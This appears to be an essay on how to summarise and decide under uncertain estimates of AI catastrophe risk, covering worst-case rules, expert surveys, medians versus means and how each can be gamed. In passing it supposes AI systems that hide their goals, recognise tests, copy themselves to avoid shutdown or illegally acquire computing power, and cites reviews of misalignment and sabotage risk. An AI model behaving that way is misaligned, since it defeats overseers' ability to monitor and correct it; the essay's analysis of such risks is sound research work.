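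A more basic criticism is that the model doesn't represent distrust of the weights. *A new axiomatization for likelihood gambles* (2012) points out that the model applies expected utility twice, and describes its "ambiguity attitude" as a second-order attitude to risk. In the calculation above, the official accepts that theory D has a probability of exactly 5% and merely dislikes the spread. Someone who thinks the 5% might be badly wrong needs a rule that lets the weights vary.

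### Worst cases over a set of weights

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 rule, the decision-maker lists every set of weights that seems reasonable, finds each option's worst expected result across those weights, and picks the option whose worst result is best. If theory D's weight again lies between 3% and 7%, immediate deployment has a worst mean risk of 6.5%. With the delay, the worst result is a 3.2% risk plus the 2% loss from waiting, or 5.2%, so the official delays.

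*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes smooth preferences as a less extreme version of the worst-case rule, which they approach as the aversion grows without limit. With the exponential φ, the equivalent known risk is the highest average risk an imaginary opponent could produce by changing the theories' weights, minus a penalty for moving them away from the originals. At strength 5, the opponent would raise theory D's weight to 73%. Averaging the worst 16% of the weight is also a worst-case rule, in which the opponent may multiply any theory's weight by up to 6.25.

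The result of the worst-case rule depends on the most extreme set of weights on the list. Raising theory D's highest weight from 7% to 20% would raise the worst mean from 6.5% to 17%, even though the official might think 20% barely conceivable. If every possible set of weights is allowed, the worst mean is theory D's own estimate of 80%, however unlikely anyone thinks the theory is.

The rule does not always favour delay, either. A pause might let a less careful developer take the lead, so suppose the resulting loss could be from 0% to 10% of what is at stake, with 2% as the best guess. The worst result for delay is then 13.2% (10% plus 3.2%), more than twice the 6.5% for deploying. An official who examines the uncertainty about only one option could therefore reach either decision, depending on which option they examine.

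### Confidence that depends on the stakes

An official can also apply the confidence approach, which Zanetti adapts, to the weights themselves. In Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013), the decision maker uses a narrow set of weights for a minor decision and a wide set for a major one, often with the worst-case rule applied within it. The table shows how this could work in the example, using invented ranges and again giving theory A the remaining weight.

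| Decision | Weights considered for theory D | Range of the mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| A small trial | 5% | 4.9% |
| A national release that officials can reverse | 3–7% | 3.3–6.5% |
| A release that nobody can reverse | 0–20% | 0.9–17% |

Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg adapted the approach to sets of scientific models in *Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles* (2021). Their case study was an insurer that uses rival models to price hurricane cover. The insurer has to take more of the models' disagreement into account when the stakes are higher.

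This improves on a fixed worst-case rule because a far-fetched weighting no longer blocks every small trial. It also explains why someone might sensibly use 5% for one purpose and refuse to rely on it for another. But somebody must still decide which set of weightings to use at which stakes, and that choice can matter as much as the weights. The most important decisions, those about human extinction, would require the widest set, so for them the approach has most of the faults of the worst-case rule.

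Splitting a decision into parts can also lower the confidence it requires. If a developer applies for ten regional licences, an official who judges them one at a time might treat each as minor and use the narrow set. A single national licence covering the same ten regions would call for a wider set, even though the total exposure is the same.

### Quantifying uncertainty without probability

Some risk analysts would go further and stop requiring confidence in catastrophe and confidence in safety to add up to 100%. Lohn (2026) illustrates the idea with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The observer has seen one side with a star and two blank sides, but doesn't know what is on the other three.

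The observer has seen three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence therefore supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might instead say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen so far. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance and closes as the observer sees more sides.

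For AI, Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence three ways, between catastrophe, no catastrophe and "don't know". The probability of catastrophe is the catastrophe share divided by the sum of the catastrophe and no-catastrophe shares. An expert who says 25% might have shares of 25%, 75% and 0%, or of 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Plausibility, the sum of the catastrophe and "don't know" shares, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn also shows that a sceptic who says 0.1% and a worried expert who says 25% could both have a Belief (catastrophe share) of 0.05% and disagree only about the evidence for safety and how much they don't know.

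Problems arise when an analyst combines experts' judgments. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the combination rule.

| Treatment of the remaining confidence | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, under either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence in safety, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
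| Confidence in safety, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and on safety with 68%. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

Lohn notes that Dempster's 4.2% matches the result from Bayes' theorem. The two match only if both experts started from even odds, so that evidence of safety lowered their estimates to 15% and 20%. If they had started from 1%, it would have taken evidence of danger to reach those estimates, and Bayes' theorem would give 81%. An analyst who doesn't ask where the experts started could be wrong by a factor of about 20.

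Belief and Plausibility don't settle the delay decision either. Suppose an official considers the four-theory table only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance, as Lohn does for a doubtful expert. Belief in catastrophe is then 1.5% and Plausibility is 71%. Halving the risk would easily justify the delay if the official used Plausibility, but not if the official used Belief. A high Plausibility may reflect little more than ignorance, since a source of the same reliability that said a technology was perfectly safe would still leave a 70% Plausibility of catastrophe.

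Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts may be less accurate with these measures because they have more practice with probabilities. The brief is mainly meant to improve communication. Its modest, sensible advice is that officials should keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

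### A best guess of low risk

Recent assessments of one developer's models show why the answers can differ. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company raised its rating for this threat from "very low" to "low".

Part of Anthropic's case is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and alignment tests. It concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each of these, so the overall claim depends on how independent they are. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, four independent pieces of evidence would reduce a 50% probability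 to about 1.2%. If all four rested on the same assumption, they might reduce it only to 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several of the four at once.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication,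 but it made no redactions.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summed up the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. Those judgments are compatible, because an official could have a low mean risk estimate for today's models and still lack the evidence to put 95% of the weight below any useful limit.

How long the low estimate lasts also depends on why it is low. Suppose the AI in theory D hides its goals but is still too weak to do much, so its risk is 1% instead of 80%. The mean in the four-theory example is then 0.9%. If a later model is strong enough to act on those goals, the mean rises to 4.9% with no change in the weights. The low figure was correct for the weak model, but it did not show that developers had solved alignment.

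METR's other reviews draw similar distinctions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) agreed that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the model had been deployed for weeks without a major incident, which is useful evidence against clumsy misbehaviour but very weak evidence against theory D.

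A regulator could respond by requiring high confidence that the risk is low, instead of a low best guess. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. If so, a limit on the 95th percentile would either block most new frontier models or encourage developers and assessors to claim more confidence than they have.

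## How the choice of summary shapes the dispute between optimists and pessimists

Two people can accept every weight and every risk in the four-theory example and still report different risks from AI. One gives the median, 0.1%, and the other gives the mean, 4.9%. A listener would probably take them for an optimist and a pessimist who disagree about how AI will behave, although they agree about that completely. Other optimists and pessimists do disagree about AI, and a listener can't distinguish the two cases by the headline figures alone.

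### Locating the disagreement

Before comparing figures, optimists and pessimists have to check that they are estimating the same event, by the same date and on the same assumptions. The choice of event can matter a great deal. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3% chance that it would reduce the population below 5,000.

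Next, the two sides agree on a list of theories, and each writes down a weight and a risk for every theory. They calculate the same summary from both sets of numbers. Any part of the gap that disappears came from using different summaries. To divide the rest between weights and risks, they recalculate with one side's weights and the other side's risks.

Suppose the optimist uses the four-theory table and reports the median of 0.1%. The pessimist weights theories A to D at 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, thinks the risk is 10% under C and 90% under D, and reports a mean of 20.3%. The table shows the mean for each combination.

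| | Optimist's weights | Pessimist's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist's risks | 4.9% | 17.3% |
| Pessimist's risks | 5.9% | 20.3% |

The two reported figures differ by a factor of 200. The factor falls to about 4 if both people use the mean, and to 10 if both use the median (0.1% and 1%). If the optimist adopted the pessimist's weights, the optimist's mean would rise by 12.5 percentage points, whereas adopting the pessimist's risks would raise it by only one. Adopting both would add 15.5 points, more than the sum of the two, because a higher risk under theory D counts for more when D has more weight. Once they agree on a summary, they should therefore spend their time on the weights, especially theory D's.

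The 2022 tournament allows a rough version of this test. Afterwards, 78 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 23 experts estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. With that assumption, the median among these superforecasters rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among these experts from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about what such an AI would do, rather than whether it would be built by 2070. The comparison is approximate because medians don't combine as probabilities do and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

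The groups disagreed less about what to do. When the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### What recent panels report

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a round held in May and June 2026, in which the question was again whether AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. The table gives their median answers.

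| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Readers can supply their own weights for the two scenarios. Someone who puts 25% on rapid progress and 75% on slow gets a risk of 4% by 2100. Every choice of weights gives a result between 2% and 10%, so people who accept these conditional estimates and disagree only about the pace of AI can differ by at most a factor of five.

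Superforecasters usually give lower estimates of AI risk than experts, but they gave a higher one for smaller harms. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. People can therefore expect serious accidents and still disagree about extinction.

Some panels report means as their headline figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm for the next five years. The top level included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of that level was 21.5% if governments and companies took no further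 precautions.

Saeri and colleagues found that 18 of 24 risks had a mean probability of at least 10%. They describe 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes in how they defined the levels could move a risk across it. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level, which is where a mean and a median are likely to differ most. But comparing the 21.5% with the Institute's 2% or 10% would not be a valid test of means against medians, because a $100 billion loss is far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

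*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, allows a fairer comparison because it gives both summaries for the same answers. Different groups of respondents each answered one of three versions of the question.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
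| Will they do so within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI do so? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The first row supports both an optimist who says that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% and a pessimist who says that researchers put it at 16% on average. At least half of those researchers answered 5% or less, which adds at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%.

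Neither figure is very reliable. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third question should have received the lowest answers, but it received the highest. The wording doubled the median and raised the mean by about a fifth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers.

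### A spread of experts is not a spread of theories

The survey's 5% and 16.2% are the median and mean of experts' estimates, and each expert may already have averaged over several theories, so these figures should not be treated as the median and mean risk across theories. Two imaginary surveys of 100 experts show why this distinction matters.

| What the experts believe | Survey median | Survey mean |
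|---|---|---|
| All 100 accept the four-theory table and report its mean | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 55 are certain of A, 30 of B, 10 of C and 5 of D | 0.1% | 4.9% |

In the first survey, every expert gives the same answer, 4.9%, which is a mean across theories ranging from 0.1% to 80%, so the median answer is also that mean. The median across experts equals the median across theories only in the second survey, where no expert has any doubts. An optimist who prefers medians therefore can't assume that a survey's median answer leaves out theory D.

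Real experts fall between these extremes. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the Institute's panel, which began with 339 experts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A chart of one answer per expert would omit that uncertainty.

Agreement can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the first question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their answers are more like one opinion repeated many times than 241 separate ones. Similar answers also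 don't show that the theories behind them agree.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake. An early question asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, and the Institute's first report treated the predicted shares as probabilities of the scenarios. But someone certain of moderate progress might still expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid. The Institute revised the report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Using those shares as weights would give the wrong mean.

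### The sceptics and the concerned

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half sceptical about AI risk and half concerned about it, to work out why they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and everyone in the concerned group was an expert in the field. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

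With equal weights, the two figures have an ordinary mean of 10% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.7%. The median depends on who was invited to the panel. The next table varies the panel's make-up and assumes that each member gives their own group's median.

| Panel | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sceptics, 10 concerned | 0.12% | 1.3% | 9.2% |
| 11 of each | Anything from 0.12% to 20% | 1.7% | 10% |
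| 10 sceptics, 12 concerned | 20% | 2.2% | 11% |

When a field is divided, the median depends mostly on whom the organiser invites. Replacing two concerned people with two sceptics would cut the median by a factor of more than 160, but the mean by less than a fifth.

The participants read background material, argued with each other and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group changed its views much. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

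The two groups' answers were much closer when they were asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this overlap. The answers suggest that many sceptics see advanced AI as dangerous but expect the danger to arrive slowly enough for people to respond. They don't prove that the groups differ only about timing, because the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes than the original one.

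The groups also disagreed about the burden of proof. Sceptics thought a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed strong evidence. Concerned participants thought building something more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. In the four-theory example, this would be a dispute about how much weight theory D should have before there is much evidence, and a better summary can't settle it.

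Some of the gap may still come from how people answer. The Institute asked everyone for a probability, which should be a mean over the theories each person takes seriously. But someone who is fairly sure of theory A might report only the risk under A. Asking them how likely A is to be wrong, and what the risk is if it is wrong, would reveal the mistake.

### Two camps

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to find the beliefs behind such estimates. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off, while those in the second see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

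Beliefs about whether future AI will have its own goals affect the weights on C and D, while beliefs about whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI affect the risk within those theories. Field found that these beliefs tend to go together, so a typical member of the tool camp would have both a lower weight on D and a lower risk under it. The mean multiplies the weight by the risk, so moderate differences in each can produce a large difference in the mean.

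Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting it. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and try to preserve themselves. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

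The evidence for this explanation is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risk, and people who were already worried may be more likely to read about safety. About 10% of the people Field invited took part. Respondents' views barely changed after Field had them read one of four short texts. The sceptics in the Institute's study had much more exposure to the arguments and didn't change their minds either.

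*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Newcomers were easier to persuade than experts. Among those with little previous exposure to the subject, 60% raised their estimates of the risk and nobody lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

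For the whole audience, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and the median from 50% to 70%. The survey offered ranges instead of exact percentages, so the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Reporting only the median would greatly exaggerate the change of opinion, since 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times.

### What each rule makes people argue about

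If officials act on the mean, the argument is mostly about theory D. Moving one point of weight from A to D adds 0.8 points to the mean, while doubling the risk under A adds less than 0.06 points. Optimists therefore need evidence that counts against D in particular.

Pessimists don't have to persuade anyone that theory D is likely. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare human welfare across several scenarios for advanced AI and find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety. In their model, greater economic growth can outweigh the danger only if extra consumption can raise wellbeing without limit. An optimist who accepts the mean can therefore point to an unlikely but enormous gain instead of arguing against D.

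The median depends on which theories hold the majority of the weight. In the four-theory example, optimists and pessimists therefore have to argue over whether A has more than 50%. Evidence that moves weight between C and D does not matter to either side. Critics of current AI systems might then concentrate on common, fixable faults, because a small shift of weight from A to B can raise the median, while doubling D's weight might not.

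If the summary is a fractile, the dispute becomes one about whether a theory's weight exceeds a cut-off. With the 95th fractile, theory D has no effect on the summary at a weight of 5% but determines it at 5.1%. Optimists and pessimists would have good reason to argue over that 0.1 percentage point difference, which is too small for any expert to estimate, and almost no reason to care whether D's weight was 6% or 30%.

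The median favours optimists when most of the weight is on safe theories, but it favours pessimists among people who expect disaster. If D had 60% of the weight and A, B and C had 25%, 10% and 5%, the median would be 80% and the mean only 48%. The Harvard audience ended with a median above its mean for the same reason. An optimist in such a group should argue for the mean, because it would include the minority view.

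### How people could game each rule

An analyst who wants a different mean can raise it by adding a far-fetched theory of disaster with a weight of a few per cent, or lower it by leaving out a serious theory. The median is harder to move this way, but merging theories can change it. An analyst can also shift a fractile by slightly adjusting any weight near the cut-off.

The list of theories is especially important when nobody can defend particular weights and the analyst gives every theory the same one. Either side can then gain influence by listing its favourite theory in several versions, even though equal weights look neutral.

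| Theories listed, with equal weights | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D once each | 1% | 21.5% |
| Five versions of A, and one each of B, C and D | 0.1% | 10.8% |
| Five versions of D, and one each of A, B and C | 80% | 50.8% |

Experts can exaggerate too. Suppose ten experts all think the risk is 5%, but one gives a false answer to influence the result.

| Exaggerated answer | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
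|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 5% | 12% | 14.5% |
| One in a billion | 5% | 0.9% | 4.5% |

One alarmist can nearly triple the mean, while one extreme optimist hardly changes it. Either can distort the geometric mean of odds, though the optimist shifts it by a larger factor. A single exaggerated estimate has little effect on the median, but an organiser can still move it by filling the panel with people who share one view.

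The simplest trick is to choose the summary after seeing the results. Nevada accused the EPA of something similar over Yucca Mountain. A different average would have changed the headline figure in Bates's essay from 1.6% to 9.7%. An agency can prevent this by naming its summary, its list of theories and its rules for inviting experts before anyone submits a number. It could also publish each expert's weights and risks so that outsiders can calculate the other summaries.

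### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people should ask whether AI risk probabilities are reliable before arguing over how to summarize them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no such theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third is personal judgment, which they consider too weak a basis for policy, even when it comes from skilled forecasters.

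Doubt about forecasters is partly statistical. A good record on elections and wars is weak evidence of how well someone judges very small probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that isn't decisive evidence that the forecasts were too high, because the result would occur about 5% of the time if 1% were right. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested even this well, because nobody has 300 resolved questions about it.

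Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that governments have to justify restrictions to the people they restrict, and that a contested guess about extinction is not enough to justify them. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Narayanan also co-authored the paper by Murphy and colleagues, which collects forecasts of things like AI's share of electricity use in 2030. This is consistent with his argument, because those forecasts can be checked within a few years.

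The criticism applies equally to low estimates, so if experts can't justify 20%, they can't justify 0.12% either. A government that declines to use a number still has to decide. In the delay example, if it deploys at once, it is acting as if the mean were below 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a government needs special justification to restrict developers but not to leave them alone. That principle is reasonable for most products, but it assumes an answer to the dispute about the burden of proof that divided the Institute's two groups.

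Their argument is strongest against false precision. If the evidence can't distinguish a mean of 2% from one of 10%, it can't settle whether to accept the delay. But a precaution that halved the risk and lost only 0.1% of everything at stake would be worthwhile at any mean above 0.2%, so even very unreliable estimates might be good enough for that decision.

### Non-canonical probabilities

A related essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, accepts that people can assign such probabilities but denies that evidence will make them agree. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable ways of analysing the evidence give about the same answer. The chance of an asteroid impact is one example, because each new observation of the orbit narrows the possibilities. According to the essay, the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, because optimistic and pessimistic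 theories both predict that nothing terrible would have happened by now.

If two theories predict the same uneventful history, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them close to where they started. Those starting odds depend on which explanations seem simple to a person, which depends on their general outlook.

Averaging over many theories may not resolve the dispute between optimists and pessimists. Suppose the risk is 80% under one group of theories and 0.1% under the other. A pessimist who starts with odds of 32 to 1 for the first group has a mean of 78%, while an optimist who starts with the same odds against it has a mean of 2.5%. Their medians are even further apart, at 80% and 0.1%.

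The same evidence can also move people's views in opposite directions. If a new AI system discovers many security flaws, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than humans' ability to control it, while another may see a useful warning that will make governments act in time.

The essay goes too far in suggesting that a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's starting beliefs unchanged. If a theory predicts a 10% chance of catastrophe in each decade, the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 38,000, so a thousand safe years would practically refute it. The argument works only for theories that predict a long period without catastrophe, as theory D may.

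A second argument in the essay is that if an existential catastrophe is defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can prove that one has occurred, because humanity might always recover later. Any test that gives an answer after a limited time must therefore misclassify some futures. This is a fair criticism of vague survey questions, but the Institute's question about the death of a tenth of humanity within five years largely avoids it.

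The essay's remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on a visible event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing power illegally and on its own. The sceptics and the concerned group tried something similar, with little success.

Even perfect agreement of this kind could widen the gap at first. Suppose both groups see an 80% risk if one theory is true and no risk otherwise, and differ only in the weight they give that theory. The sceptics give it 0.15%, for an overall risk of 0.12%, and the concerned group gives it 25%, for an overall risk of 20%. They agree that certain independent warning signs are each ten times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false.

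| Warning signs seen | Sceptics' risk | Concerned group's risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 62% | 60 |
| 3 | 48% | 80% | 32 |
| 5 | 79% | 80% | Less than 1 |

After one warning, the groups are three times as far apart as before, although they interpreted it in the same way. Reassuring evidence would bring them together faster. A single result that is ten times as likely if the dangerous theory is false would lower the concerned group's estimate to 2.6% and the sceptics' to 0.01%.
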